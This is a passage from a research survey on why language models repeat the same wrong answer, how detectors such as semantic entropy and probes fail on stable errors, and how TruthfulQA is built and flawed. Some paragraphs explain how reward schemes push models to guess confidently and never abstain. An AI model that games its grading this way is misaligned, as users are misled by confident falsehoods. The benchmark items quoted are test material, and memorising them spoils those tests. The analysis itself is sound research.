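*Honesty over Accuracy* (2025) bases its reward only on the answer key. A right answer scores 1, an abstention scores 0 and a wrong answer scores −λ, where λ is the penalty. Answering is worthwhile only if the chance of being right exceeds λ/(1 + λ), which is 50 percent for a penalty of 1 and about 83 percent for a penalty of 5. Ten false answers about the Wall would each score −λ even if they all agreed, and a single abstention among them would score higher. Telling a model about the penalty is much less effective than training with it. Leading models that were only told about the penalty typically abstained less than 1 percent of the time and still made errors on more than 10 percent of questions, even with a penalty of 100.

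### Token probability as the gate

Sampling ten answers to every training question takes time. In August 2026, *Can a Model Catch Its Own Hallucinations for Free?* (Asaria, Salomone and Gandhi) tested a faster signal. The model answers each question once with greedy decoding, and the software averages the log-probabilities of the answer's tokens. The fraction of questions with the lowest averages gets the target "I'm not sure", and the rest keep the model's own answer, as in semantic-entropy fine-tuning.

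This signal is related to agreement across samples but not identical to it. An answer made of highly probable tokens will usually recur across samples, but a model that consistently gives the same answer can spread its probability over several wordings and appear uncertain by this measure.

Asaria and colleagues ran the recipe on six open models with 1 to 8 billion parameters and compared it with a version that used correctness labels to decide where to abstain. They tested both on 700 factual questions about people and things absent from the training questions, and a separate model judged the answers. They set the threshold so that the label-free model had about the same coverage, the share of questions it answers, as the label-trained one. The last column below multiplies coverage by the error rate.

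| Model | Wrong before training | Wrong among answers, labels | Wrong among answers, token probability | Coverage, token probability | Wrong answers as a share of all questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 70.7% | 40.0% | 38.5% | 19% | 7.3% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 59.4% | 21.1% | 17.1% | 28% | 4.8% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 44.5% | 14.9% | 16.4% | 38% | 6.2% |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 75.9% | 31.6% | 28.6% | 8% | 2.3% |
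| Qwen3-4B | 66.0% | 21.8% | 18.5% | 9% | 1.7% |
| Qwen3-8B | 57.9% | 20.8% | 17.9% | 19% | 3.4% |

The confidence intervals for the two methods overlapped on all six models. Asaria and colleagues call this parity, but add that failing to detect a difference doesn't prove that none exists. They trained each model only once per method, so the intervals don't include the variation between training runs.

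Both methods achieved low error rates by making the models abstain from most questions. Before training, Qwen3-4B answered about 34 percent of the questions correctly. After training, the label-free version answered only 9 percent of them, and its correct answers covered about 7 percent of all the questions. Of the few answers each model still gave, between 16 and 39 percent were wrong, even though the model was confident enough in them to pass a demanding threshold.

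The label-trained models kept a similar share of errors. A label can mark the Wall question as one to decline, but the test questions were about other subjects, and a model that has learned to decline one myth still needs some internal sign to recognise another. The similar results may mean that both versions learned to follow much the same sense of uncertainty. If so, using labels only to decide where to abstain would do little to reduce confident errors outside the training set.

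Asaria and colleagues name confidently wrong answers as the method's main weakness. They report wrong answers on 39 percent of all items, including 36 percent of all items where the wrong answer was too confident for the signal to flag. Those figures cannot describe the results in the table, where models answered at most 38 percent of the questions and got about 2 to 7 percent of all questions wrong. The figures must come from a looser threshold with much higher coverage, but they do not specify the threshold or the model.

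The paper acknowledges that these items keep the model's own wrong answer as the training target, so the model learns from it, as with the Wall in the semantic-entropy recipe. Measuring confidence by agreement across samples instead of token probability would probably catch few of these errors. *The Alignment Paradox* (2026) examined answers to which instruction-tuned models gave a probability of at least 0.95. Among these, agreement across samples separated right answers from wrong ones with an AUROC of 0.535 for Mistral-7B and 0.516 for Qwen-8B, close to the 0.5 expected from guessing.

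## How often models repeat the same error, and whether detectors notice

Training a model on its own consistent answers does little harm if those answers are nearly always right. The damage depends on how many of the model's errors are stable and whether some other signal can detect them. In 2025, Tan and colleagues measured both in open models, and later work has mostly tested or extended their results.

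### Larger models make fewer errors, but not fewer stable ones

Tan and colleagues used SciQ, a set of science questions, and TriviaQA. Under their strict test, a wrong answer counted as self-consistent only if all fifteen extra samples matched it in meaning. They discarded refusals. Llama-3.1-70B graded the answers, and in a manual review of 300 of its labels, one was disputed.

Inconsistent errors fell steeply with model size across five Qwen2.5 models, with 3 to 72 billion parameters, and four Llama models, with 1 to 70 billion. The number of self-consistent errors stayed roughly level or rose slightly, so they made up a growing share of the mistakes. For example, if a small model made 400 inconsistent errors and 100 self-consistent ones, and a large model made 100 of each, total errors would fall from 500 to 200, but the self-consistent share would rise from a fifth to a half.

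The number of repeated errors can stay the same across model sizes even if the questions answered wrongly change. A larger model may correct some of the smaller one's myths but settle on false answers to questions where the smaller one guessed. These changes could cancel out, leaving the same total as if the same errors had persisted at every size.

*HACK* (2025) studied errors that models make on questions whose answers they know, and classed between 9 and 43 percent of these errors as highly certain, depending on the model, the prompt and the measure of certainty. High certainty is a looser condition than sixteen matching answers.

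### Every detector does worse on stable errors

To compare detectors, Tan and colleagues built two test sets from each dataset. One contained right answers and self-consistent errors, the other right answers and the same number of inconsistent errors. They tried four kinds of detector:

- **Token probability** averages the log-probabilities of the answer's tokens.
- **P(True)** asks the model whether its own answer is true. Unlike in the *Nature* experiments, the model does not see its other samples.
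- **Semantic entropy** uses ten samples at a temperature of 0.5.
- **A probe**, here a small neural network, reads the model's activations at the last token of the answer. It learns from correctness labels, either on the same dataset as the test or on the other one.

The table gives AUROC for two of the eight combinations of model and dataset. The last column is the average drop over all eight.

| Detector | Llama-3.1-8B, SciQ: inconsistent | Llama-3.1-8B, SciQ: self-consistent | Qwen2.5-14B, TriviaQA: inconsistent | Qwen2.5-14B, TriviaQA: self-consistent | Average drop |
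|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Token probability | 0.82 | 0.63 | 0.65 | 0.49 | 0.19 |
| P(True) | 0.76 | 0.63 | 0.85 | 0.71 | 0.12 |
| Semantic entropy | 0.88 | 0.46 | 0.91 | 0.44 | 0.42 |
| Probe, trained on the other dataset | 0.91 | 0.73 | 0.92 | 0.79 | 0.14 |
| Probe, trained on the same dataset | 0.92 | 0.79 | 0.96 | 0.85 | 0.10 |

Semantic entropy was the best of the three untrained methods on inconsistent errors and the worst on self-consistent ones, where its AUROC was below 0.5 in six of the eight combinations. An AUROC this low can occur when self-consistent errors tie with unanimous right answers. For example, if every self-consistent error and 92 percent of the right answers have an entropy of zero, the AUROC is 0.46.

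This result is partly true by definition. Tan and colleagues sorted the errors by whether samples at a temperature of 0.5 agreed, then tested a detector that measures agreement at the same temperature. The sorting put low-entropy errors in one set and most high-entropy errors in the other, which pushes the detector's scores on the two sets apart. The score of 0.46 confirms the limitation that the method's inventors described, but it is not independent evidence that stable errors are hard to detect.

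The other detectors don't compare samples, so their drops are more informative. Token probability averages only 0.56 on self-consistent errors, as expected, since an answer that recurs fifteen times usually has a high probability. P(True) averages 0.66. A model prompted to evaluate its own stable error will often rate it as correct, presumably for the same reason that it gave the answer.

Probes perform best, averaging 0.81 when trained on the same dataset and 0.75 when trained on the other. But each probe for self-consistent errors was trained on examples of that kind of error alone, an advantage a deployed probe may lack, since a developer who collects mistakes without sorting them would train on a mixture. Tan and colleagues suggest that a model's own activations may not contain enough information to find its stable errors, and they got better results by adding a second model's activations.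 Still, 0.81 is far above chance, so the model's own activations do contain some of that information.

*When the Wrong Key Wins* (2026), a comparison on Llama-3.1-8B, likewise found that no family of detectors led on every benchmark. For errors that stem from wrong rather than missing knowledge, it recommends comparison with outside evidence.

### Removing the circularity

In *The Detectability Gap*, Darshan, A and colleagues (2026) examined how much of the gap remains when the sorting and the scoring use different measurements. They tested Qwen2.5-7B, Llama-3.1-8B and two diffusion language models, LLaDA and Dream, which fill in a masked text over many steps instead of writing from left to right. They drew three answers to each question and kept the questions on which all three were wrong. If at least two of the three matched, they counted the error as repeated. For instance, when asked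 which sport the footballer Masahito Noto plays, LLaDA answered baseball all three times.

A plain disagreement score detected varied errors much better than repeated ones, with an average AUROC gap of 0.40. But the score was almost perfectly correlated with the statistic used to sort the errors, so Darshan and colleagues treat this gap as a description of the method. When they kept the sorting but changed the score, the average gap fell to 0.21 for a score based on differences in wording across the full responses, and to 0.15 for one based on distances between numerical representations of their meaning. The gap was positive for all four models on all three datasets. Roughly half of the original gap, or somewhat more, therefore came from using nearly the same measurement to sort the errors and to detect them.

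These replacement scores still came from the samples used to sort the errors. A stricter test used eighteen LLaDA answers to each of 150 questions, nine to sort the errors and the other nine to compute the scores. The wording gap was 0.31 on TriviaQA, 0.14 on HotpotQA, whose questions require combining facts, and 0.07 on PopQA, whose questions cover entities of varying popularity. The effect nearly vanished on PopQA, where the gap in meaning was only 0.02.

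The last test used a classifier based on how a diffusion model's confidence changed as it settled each token within a single answer, rather than on agreement between answers. It detected repeated errors better than chance, with an AUROC between 0.60 and 0.79. It too did better on varied errors, and did so in every case, although for Dream the difference was statistically significant on only one of three datasets.

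### How an average hides the problem

Most papers report one AUROC for all errors together. AUROC is an average over pairs of one wrong and one right answer, and the wrong answer in each pair is either self-consistent or inconsistent. If s is the share of errors that are self-consistent, then

overall AUROC = s × (AUROC on self-consistent errors) + (1 − s) × (AUROC on inconsistent errors).

The formula is exact when both kinds of error face the same set of right answers. It is an approximation for the scores that Tan's group published, because they come from separate test sets. With their results for Llama-3.1-8B on SciQ, it gives these figures:

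| Share of errors that are self-consistent | Semantic entropy | Token probability | P(True) | Probe, same dataset |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.88 | 0.82 | 0.76 | 0.92 |
| A fifth | 0.80 | 0.78 | 0.74 | 0.90 |
| Half | 0.67 | 0.73 | 0.69 | 0.86 |
| Four fifths | 0.55 | 0.67 | 0.65 | 0.82 |

A detector can score 0.80 overall, close to the 0.79 that semantic entropy averaged in the *Nature* experiments, while doing worse than chance on one error in five. The ranking of detectors also depends on the share of errors that are self-consistent. On these numbers, token probability overtakes semantic entropy once that share reaches about 27 percent, and P(True) does so at about 42 percent. A developer who picks a detector by testing it on a small model with many scattered errors could find it the wrong choice for a larger one.

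The formula matches a result from Darshan and colleagues, who tested LLaDA on TriviaQA. They found that 77.4 percent of its errors were repeated. The disagreement score had an AUROC of 0.506 on the repeated errors and 0.963 on the rest. From these figures, the formula gives an overall AUROC of 0.609, the same as the measured value.

Suppose a model answers 700 of 1,000 questions correctly, 630 of them unanimously, and an application shows users only unanimous answers. If 60 of the 300 wrong answers are also unanimous, users see 690 answers, of which 9 percent are wrong. If 150 are unanimous, users see 780 answers, of which 19 percent are wrong. The errors users see are all stable, so checking agreement again won't remove them.

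*Rethinking Hallucinations* (2026) tested four common detectors, including SelfCheckGPT, on TruthfulQA, a benchmark of questions about popular misconceptions. Each detector's scores were significantly related to whether a model gave the same answer when the prompt was reworded, but none were significantly related to whether the answer was right.

### Fabricated citations and confident refusals

A model can also look certain within a single answer. *Epistemic Observability in Language Models* (Mason and Anand, 2026) measured token entropy, the spread of the model's probabilities for each next token, averaged over one answer. Unlike semantic entropy, it requires no repeated sampling. The study gave four open models, with 4 to 8 billion parameters, 100 questions with known answers and 100 that invited made-up answers, such as questions about nonexistent people, diseases or papers.

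Token entropy separated the two halves with an AUROC of 0.757, compared with 0.63 for response length. The models' stated confidence did worse than chance, with an AUROC between 0.28 and 0.36, because they tended to report more confidence in their fabrications than in their correct answers. Since half the questions were traps, these figures describe how models react to false premises better than they describe everyday mistakes.

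Mason and Anand also worked out how much the signal helps when only some answers can be checked. Without checks, 75.8 percent of responses were acceptable. Checking the most suspicious 30 percent and replacing confirmed fabrications with an abstention raised this to 87.6 percent when responses were ranked by length, and to 90.2 percent when they were ranked by token entropy.

One of the signal's two failures involved citations. A model can invent a plausible author, year and title with low entropy, while the details of a real paper are harder to recall and raise the entropy. A detector that treats high entropy as a warning would therefore flag real references before invented ones. Mason and Anand give no separate score for this effect, but they worked around it by checking whether each cited source existed, which brought the total at the 30 percent budget to 91.8 percent.

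The other failure involved refusals. A model that has learned to decline unanswerable questions produces "I don't know" with low entropy, so this measure can't distinguish a refusal from a confidently stated fact. Agreement across samples has the same weakness, because abstention training often teaches one fixed phrase, and a model that gives that phrase in all ten samples has a semantic entropy of zero. Anyone who measures agreement after such training has to separate refusals from answers first, as Tan's group did, or the refusals will be counted as knowledge.

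The paper's account of token entropy isn't entirely consistent. One illustration shows plausible fabrications with high entropy, while the caption to another describes fabricated responses as lower in entropy than factual ones. The direction of the difference may vary with the type of question, as it does for citations. If so, a threshold chosen on one type could fail on another.

Mason and Anand support their argument with two theorems. The first applies to questions such as what a Dr. Yamamoto's 2021 study concluded about mitochondrial decay. An honest model should report the conclusion if the study exists and abstain if it doesn't. But a model whose output depends only on the question must behave identically in both cases, and it can't give more than half its probability to each of these two responses. The second theorem concerns training. If checking a claim takes more resources than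 a supervisor has, the supervisor gives it the same reward whether it is true or false, so the model can't learn from the reward to distinguish the two cases.

A computer has checked the proofs, but how far they apply depends on their assumptions. The first theorem treats the model as fixed across both possible worlds, whereas a real study usually leaves traces in the training text, which can change what the model learns. The second theorem applies more easily to self-consistency. If a supervisor sees only that ten answers agree and rewards the agreement, a repeated false claim earns the same reward as a true one.

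### How the count depends on the settings

A model's rate of self-consistent error depends on how researchers sample and grade its answers, and temperature has a large effect. Suppose a model answers a question in one token and, at a temperature of 1, gives the same wrong answer 90 percent of the time and one other answer the rest of the time. Halving the temperature squares the odds of the wrong answer from 9 to 1 to 81 to 1, so it now appears almost 99 percent of the time. The chance that fifteen samples all repeat it rises from 21 percent to 83 percent. The error would probably now be classed as self-consistent instead of inconsistent, even though the model itself is unchanged.

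Some results are less sensitive to temperature. *HACK* found similar results with semantic entropy at temperatures of 0.5 and 1, though it did not require a model's answers to be unanimous to count the model as certain.

The number of samples matters for the same reason. An error that has a 0.9 probability of appearing in each sample will appear in every sample in 73 percent of runs of three, 35 percent of runs of ten and less than 1 percent of runs of fifty. Researchers who draw many samples therefore tend to set a threshold such as 80 percent agreement. With few samples, the classification is noisy. When Darshan and colleagues re-sorted errors using eighteen samples instead of three, about 79 percent kept their label.

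Their results also show how much the percentage of errors counted as repeated depends on the rule for deciding that two answers match. The main experiments compared the words in short answers. A second version required each answer to entail the other, as semantic entropy does. The table gives the percentage under each rule.

| Model | TriviaQA, shared words | TriviaQA, entailment | PopQA, shared words | PopQA, entailment |
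|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaDA 8B | 77.4 | 43.8 | 65.1 | 19.7 |
| Dream 7B | 30.3 | 20.2 | 16.4 | 6.6 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 76.9 | 41.5 | 58.8 | 22.7 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 66.5 | 41.2 | 65.0 | 56.4 |

Neither column gives the true share, because matching on shared words can merge answers that differ in a crucial detail, and a strict entailment test can split answers that mean the same. The design also pushes the percentages up, because it leaves out any question the model got right in even one of three samples, and many inconsistent errors occur on those questions. The share for Qwen2.5-7B on PopQA ranges from a fifth to three fifths on the same responses, depending on the column, so figures from different papers can't safely be compared.

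The differences between models are more robust. Dream repeated its errors least under both rules. A question that produces a stable error in one model can produce varying errors in another. For example, when asked for Dickens's last, unfinished novel, LLaDA answered *Bleak House* three times, while Dream gave three different wrong answers.

Mistakes in the answer key inflate the count of stable errors. If the reference answer is wrong and the model consistently gives the right one, the model appears to have a self-consistent error. Suppose a model gives the right answer every time on 800 questions, and the key is wrong on 1 percent of them. That creates 8 false cases. They make up about 12 percent of the apparent stable errors if the model also has 60 genuine ones, but nearly half if a better model has only 10. Counting stable errors in stronger models therefore requires a more accurate answer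 key.

Counts of repeated errors can also include refusals. Darshan and colleagues count a case in which Llama-3.1-8B replied three times that there are several St George's Cathedrals and it could not determine which one the question referred to. That is arguably the best response to a vague question. However, an automated recheck of LLaDA's repeated errors reclassified only 6 of 1,214 as correct, so overly strict matching against the answer key explains very few of them.

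### Newer models and models that reason

No published study appears to have counted self-consistent factual errors, in Tan's sense, in the leading models of late 2026. The closest measurements are of somewhat older models, and most use multiple-choice questions or mathematics problems instead of open factual questions.

In *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?*, Ding (2026) analysed 265,000 answers from OpenAI's GPT-4.1 family. Students in a graduate course had collected them by asking each question fifty times at a temperature of 1. On GPQA Diamond, a set of four-option graduate-level science questions, GPT-4.1 gave the same answer at least 80 percent of the time in 77 percent of cases. In 48 percent of those cases, the answer was wrong. The model's majority answer was wrong 52 percent of the time overall, so about seven in ten of its errors had high agreement. GPT-4.1 mini was about as accurate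 but gave less consistent answers, and when it reasoned step by step, 28 percent of its high-agreement answers were wrong. *Decomposing Wrong-Consensus Agreement in LLM Self-Consistency* (2026) reports a similar range for the family, with high-agreement answers correct 42 to 83 percent of the time.

Ding also ran a small check on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7, with ten samples for each of 48 questions. For 88 percent of the questions, at least eight of the ten samples gave the same answer, and that shared answer was wrong 36 percent of the time. That is about 15 errors, too few to estimate the error rate precisely.

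Some of this agreement comes from the format. With four options, there are few possible wrong answers, and a model may favour an option for its position. When Ding shuffled the options on 48 questions, GPT-4.1 kept the same majority answer across orders on only 56 percent of them. Some of the answer keys may also be wrong. The 48 percent figure is therefore a poor estimate of how many settled false beliefs the model has, though it is still a reason for caution about trusting agreement on this test.

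Evidence that reasoning models repeat the same errors is mixed. In *AI Achieves a Perfect LSAT Score*, Ku (2026) gave GPT-5, Claude Opus 4, Gemini 2.5 Pro and several other models 1,037 questions from the American law school entrance exam, five times each. Ku concludes that the leading models' errors are deterministic and that the wrong answer typically comes up all five times, but the published counts don't support this. GPT-5 got about 28 questions wrong on the first sample, and a majority vote over five samples corrected 18 of them, so at most 10 could have been wrong all five times. Across the five strongest models, voting corrected roughly half of the first-sample errors. The exception was a separate test of 77 questions, where voting corrected neither of GPT-5's two errors.

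Althoubi (2026), in *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices*, compared the same two models, Qwen3-8B and Qwen3-32B, with reasoning on and off. For each problem, Althoubi computed the chance that two randomly chosen wrong answers match. If a model gives one wrong answer four times and another twice, the chance is (4 × 3 + 2 × 1) / (6 × 5), or 47 percent. Reasoning raised the average in all ten comparisons. For the 32-billion-parameter model, it rose from 30 to 49 percent on MATH-500, a set of competition problems, and from 61 to 74 percent on GPQA Diamond. The average also rose when Althoubi included only problems that the model got wrong at least twice in both modes, so the increase wasn't just because the problems it still got wrong with reasoning were harder.

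Models made fewer errors when they reasoned first, but those errors were more likely to match. The share of problems on which fewer than half the samples were right fell by a factor of 2.7 on average. Agreement between samples was still a good detector overall, with an AUROC of 0.92 to 0.94 on MATH-500 and 0.81 to 0.83 on the other benchmarks, though each score was slightly lower than without reasoning. Token probability was less dependable. In a detector that combined six signals, a high probability for the final answer counted in favour of correctness when the 8-billion-parameter model answered directly, but against it when the model reasoned first.

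Strong models can still make different errors from one trial to the next on difficult problems. On one part of a research-level physics problem, *Probing the Critical Point (CritPt) of AI Reasoning* (2025) found that most of the failing models invented numbers and gave a different answer in each trial, so checking whether the answers agreed would have caught those errors. By contrast, *Confidently Wrong* (2026), which tested models on eligibility rules with nested exceptions, describes one applicant whom Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrongly rejected in all three runs. Several of its results changed in a repeat of the tests six weeks later, and Opus 4.6's accuracy on that set of rules rose from 89.7 to 98.5 percent under the same model name. An error that looks completely stable when measured can therefore disappear after an unannounced update.

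## Where stable falsehoods come from and which benchmarks expose them

When a model gives the same wrong answer ten times out of ten, something must be biasing every sample toward that answer. Researchers have suggested several causes: false claims repeated in the training text, facts that have changed since the text was written, a famous name that displaces a similar but less famous one, and later training that makes a model settle on one of its guesses. The evidence is strongest for repeated false claims, partly because researchers have built a benchmark to find them.

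### Facts the model never saw and falsehoods it saw often

Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) begin *Why Language Models Hallucinate* with a fact that a model is unlikely to have learned, the birthday of first author Adam Kalai. They asked DeepSeek-V3, a large open model, for the date and told it to answer only if it knew. In three attempts it answered 3 July, 15 June and 1 January, all of which are wrong because his birthday is in autumn.

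Kalai and colleagues explain why language models make false statements by comparing producing true statements with recognising them. They consider a test that mixes equal numbers of true statements and plausible false ones. Any language model can classify the statements by accepting those to which it gives more than a certain probability and rejecting the others. They prove that a calibrated model produces errors at a rate at least about twice its error rate on the test, provided that there are many more false statements than true ones. Nothing in the training text helps a model recognise the birthday of a person the text never mentions. A model that answers such questions will often be wrong, even if every sentence it learned from was true.

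How often depends on how many facts are rare. Kalai and colleagues use an estimator that goes back to Alan Turing, in which the share of observations that occur exactly once in a sample approximates the chance that the next observation will be new. If 20 percent of the birthday facts in the training text appear once, a base model should get at least about 20 percent of birthdays wrong. The full bound, which holds with a probability of at least 99 percent, is

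error rate ≥ s − 2/E − (35 + 6 ln N)/√N − δ

where s is the share of training examples that are one-off facts, E is the number of possible wrong answers, N is the number of training examples and δ is the model's miscalibration. For birthdays, E is 364. With a billion examples, perfect calibration and a share of 20 percent, the minimum error rate is 18.9 percent. A model that always replies "I don't know" avoids these errors, but only by having a large δ.

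The theorem counts errors whether or not they repeat. But in its setting, all wrong dates are equally plausible, so a calibrated model's guesses should vary, as DeepSeek's did. Most errors on rarely seen facts should therefore be inconsistent, and semantic entropy can detect errors of that kind.

Errors learned from false text should repeat. Suppose 80 percent of the passages about whether the Great Wall is visible from the Moon claim that it is. A model that fits this text perfectly will answer "yes" 80 percent of the time at a temperature of 1. At a temperature of 0.5, the odds of "yes" rise from 4:1 to 16:1, and all ten samples are "yes" in more than half of ten-sample runs. Greedy decoding gives "yes" every time. More training on the same text would not help, because the model has already learned what the text contains.

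Kalai and colleagues discuss false training text under the heading "garbage in, garbage out" and expect it to raise error rates further, but their theorems assume error-free training text and so cover only missing facts. An earlier framework by Kalai and Vempala could not represent the problem, because it defines a fact as any statement that the source of the training documents could produce (*Innovation*, 2026). By this definition, a model that repeats the Great Wall myth after learning it from its training documents is not hallucinating.

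Some errors fall between a guess and a settled belief. When Kalai and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3 how many Ds there are in "DEEPSEEK", it answered 2 or 3 in all ten trials, although the answer is 1. They attribute this to a poor model of the task, because language models receive the word in chunks such as "EEP" and "SEE" instead of individual letters. DeepSeek-R1, which reasons before answering, spelled the word out and counted correctly. Unlike belief in a myth, this kind of error can disappear without new information about the world.

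### Old facts, famous neighbours and narrowed guesses

An outdated fact should behave much like a myth. If a country elects a new president after a model's training text ends, every relevant passage names the old one, so the model should give the same wrong answer each time. Direct evidence is scarce because the main factual benchmarks exclude such questions. *Measuring short-form factuality in large language models* (Wei, Nguyen and colleagues, 2024) introduced SimpleQA, OpenAI's set of short factual questions, and required answers that would not change over time. A question about a character's partner in a television series, for instance, had to specify the season. *The FACTS Leaderboard* (2025) similarly requires each fact in its test of recalled knowledge to be permanent or tied to a date in the question. These rules keep the answer keys valid, but a good score does not show how a model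 handles facts that have expired.

The evidence that confusion between similar entities causes stable falsehoods consists of examples. In *Rethinking Hallucinations*, Ganesh, Shokri and Farnadi list questions to which Llama3-8B-Instruct gave the same wrong answer under many versions of the prompt. When asked who first refused to give up a bus seat to a white passenger during the US civil rights movement, it chose Rosa Parks over Claudette Colvin, who had refused nine months earlier. When asked for Americans who won the Nobel Prize in Physics, it chose an answer naming Enrico Fermi, who was born in Italy, over one naming Albert Michelson. In both cases it chose the more famous name. Confusion with a more famous name is a plausible explanation, but Ganesh and colleagues arrived at it by searching the web after seeing the errors, and nobody has tested it by, for example, changing how often each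 name appears in a training set.

Similar entities do not always produce stable errors. For the cancer drug sotorasib, discussed earlier, a model alternated between two nearly identical targets. Stability may depend on how common the two names are. A much more common name would receive nearly all the probability, while samples would split between names that are about equally common.

Post-training, the tuning that turns a base model into an assistant, could produce stable errors even without false text in the training data. Kalai and colleagues point out that most benchmarks give one point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or an abstention. Nine of the ten popular benchmarks they examined worked this way. They prove that abstaining is never the best strategy under such grading, whatever the model's beliefs about the answer.

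The same scoring also favours repeating one guess. Suppose a calibrated base model gives five candidate answers probabilities of 30, 25, 20, 15 and 10 percent. If it samples from them, it is right 22.5 percent of the time, the sum of the squared probabilities. If it always gives the first candidate, it is right 30 percent of the time. Training that rewards right answers therefore pushes the model towards always giving the first candidate, which is wrong on 70 percent of such questions. This makes the model's errors self-consistent without adding to its knowledge.

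Some evidence suggests that this happens in practice. Kalai and colleagues reprint OpenAI's calibration charts for GPT-4, which was well calibrated on multiple-choice questions before reinforcement learning and less so afterwards. Ganesh and colleagues reordered the answer options for a question about treating Lyme disease in a pregnant patient, taken from the medical question set Med-HALT. The base model Llama3-8B changed its answer with the order. Its tuned version, Llama3-8B-Instruct, chose tetracycline every time, although the drug carries known risks in pregnancy and the right answer was amoxicillin. A single question cannot show a general effect, and tuning can also remove stable errors. Kalai and colleagues cite several studies in which post-training reduced common misconceptions and conspiracy theories. Post-training may therefore correct the myths that developers target while making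 guesses about everything else more consistent.

### TruthfulQA and the mistakes people make

In *TruthfulQA*, Lin, Hilton and Evans (2021) looked for questions that a model would get wrong because it had learned its training text well. Most question sets at the time tested whether models had learned enough. They introduced the term "imitative falsehood" for a false answer that has a high likelihood under the text a model was trained on, such as "Cracking your knuckles can give you arthritis". A wrong product of two large numbers doesn't qualify, because the model made that error by failing to generalise.

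The benchmark has 817 questions in 38 categories, including health, law, finance and conspiracies. Lin and colleagues wrote questions that some people would answer wrongly and tested them on the largest version of GPT-3, sampling several answers at temperatures above zero. They discarded any question that the model consistently answered correctly, which left 437. They then used what they had learned to write 380 more, which they didn't test. Because the filter kept only questions that the model answered wrongly at least some of the time, the failure rate on the filtered questions doesn't estimate how often a model repeats myths in ordinary use.

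An answer counts as truthful if it asserts nothing false, so "I have no comment" is truthful. Lin and colleagues therefore also scored whether answers were informative. With its best prompt, an instruction to avoid common myths and answer only when certain, GPT-3 was truthful on 58 percent of questions. A human participant with internet access was truthful on 94 percent. GPT-3's answers were both truthful and informative on 21 percent of questions, compared with 87 percent for the human.

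The result that made the benchmark famous was that larger models did worse. The table shows GPT-3 with the standard prompt.

| Parameters | Truthful | Informative | Truthful and informative |
|---|---|---|---|
| 350 million | 37.0% | 72.7% | 14.2% |
| 1.3 billion | 31.9% | 86.3% | 19.3% |
| 6.7 billion | 23.6% | 95.5% | 19.3% |
| 175 billion | 20.4% | 97.6% | 18.2% |

The last column complicates the usual reading because the largest model gave slightly more answers that were both true and useful than the smallest. It was less truthful overall because it gave far fewer answers that were true but not useful. When asked what happens if you smash a mirror, the smallest model replied only that you smash a mirror, while the largest said you would have seven years of bad luck. Larger models were better at producing the expected answer, which on these questions was often a superstition.

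Lin and colleagues tested whether odd wording caused the errors. They changed one to three words in each question to make an ordinary control question of the same form. GPT-3 falsely said that fortune cookies originated in China, but correctly said that chocolate chip cookies originated in the United States. Larger models did better on the control questions. Lin and colleagues also paraphrased the original questions, and the scores barely changed. GPT-3 said under both wordings that goldfish have a three-second memory. The pattern also appeared in the GPT-Neo/J family, which Lin and colleagues had not used to filter the questions.

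TruthfulQA scores no longer fall as models get larger. An appendix to the original paper already showed newer models from Anthropic, OpenAI and DeepMind improving with size at the top end, though slowly. In *New, improved multiple-choice TruthfulQA* (2025), Lin, Chua and Evans reported that the most capable models now often scored highest, and that even base models seemed to improve with scale. Tuned models still scored well above base models of similar general ability, which suggests that post-training accounts for much of the improvement. In the previous section, Tan and colleagues found that the number of self-consistent errors stayed level or rose slightly with size. These results are compatible only if those errors came mostly from something other than famous myths. Tan and colleagues used SciQ and TriviaQA, which were not designed around misconceptions.

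### What a TruthfulQA score measures now

Lin and colleagues designed TruthfulQA for free-form answers, but grading those takes time, so many researchers use a multiple-choice version instead. That version pairs one right answer with four or five wrong ones. Many of the wrong ones are paraphrases of each other, because the reference answers were originally used to recognise different wordings. A model that sees all the options can do well by picking the odd one out.

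The 2025 revision offers two options, one true and one false, which Lin, Chua and Evans matched in length and format where possible. They found that nearly all tested models scored higher with two options than with the full list, and concluded that models had probably not been exploiting the longer list. The comparison is a weak test because guessing earns 50 percent with two options and about 20 percent or less with five or six. A model could gain several points from the odd-one-out trick and still score lower on the longer version.

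The two-option version has its own flaw, which *Judging by the Cover* measured in September 2026. Of the true answers, 25 percent begin with a negation, compared with 6 percent of the false ones. True answers also tend to be longer and more hedged. A simple classifier using six such features, including word count and the number of negations, picked the true answer with 68.9 percent accuracy without seeing the question. At the time, 16 of the 18 models on a public TruthfulQA leaderboard scored lower. The classifier would get a question about the Great Wall right by choosing "No, it is too narrow to see from that distance" over "Yes, you can see it", but it would make the same choice if the wall were visible.

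The leaderboard is a poor guide to the state of the art. Its list of 18 models probably reflects who still publishes a score. Lin, Chua and Evans judged in January 2025 that the best model they tested, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, was probably already close to human performance on the two-option version of TruthfulQA. A test of current models would also need care with the answer format. In *TriEval* (2026), Claude Haiku scored 0 out of 30 on TruthfulQA questions because it wrote explanations where the grader expected a single letter.

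*Judging by the Cover* also repairs TruthfulQA by repeatedly removing the pairs that contribute most to the difference in style, which leaves 476 of the 790. On these, the six-feature classifier is right 52.2 percent of the time, and the ranking of 14 open models stays close to the original, with a rank correlation of 0.915. Two benchmarks for testing hallucination detectors are worse affected than TruthfulQA. The same features separate true from false answers with an AUROC of 0.821 on MedHallu and 0.973 on HaluEval's question-answering set.

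Style can also mislead detectors in the opposite direction. *A Geometric Taxonomy of Hallucinations in LLMs* (2026) tested several on TruthfulQA's pairs of true and false answers. A score based on similarity between question and answer had an AUROC of 0.365, and one based on a trained entailment classifier had 0.311. Both tended to rate the myth above the true answer, apparently because the myths are short and confident while the corrections are qualified. A classifier trained on the pairs reached 0.731, but the paper attributes this to the same difference in style. Anyone who trains a truth probe on these pairs has to check that it has learned more than this difference.

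Recent tests of misconceptions outside TruthfulQA are small. *MRI-Eval* (2026), a benchmark on magnetic resonance imaging, includes ten questions about common misconceptions. Claude Opus 4.6 answered all ten correctly, Claude Sonnet 4.6, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro answered nine, and Llama 3.3 70B answered eight. Every model except Opus 4.6 missed the same question. Ten questions are too few to rank the models, but the results are consistent with current models having learned most of the standard corrections, at least in one technical field.

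### Changing the prompt instead of the seed

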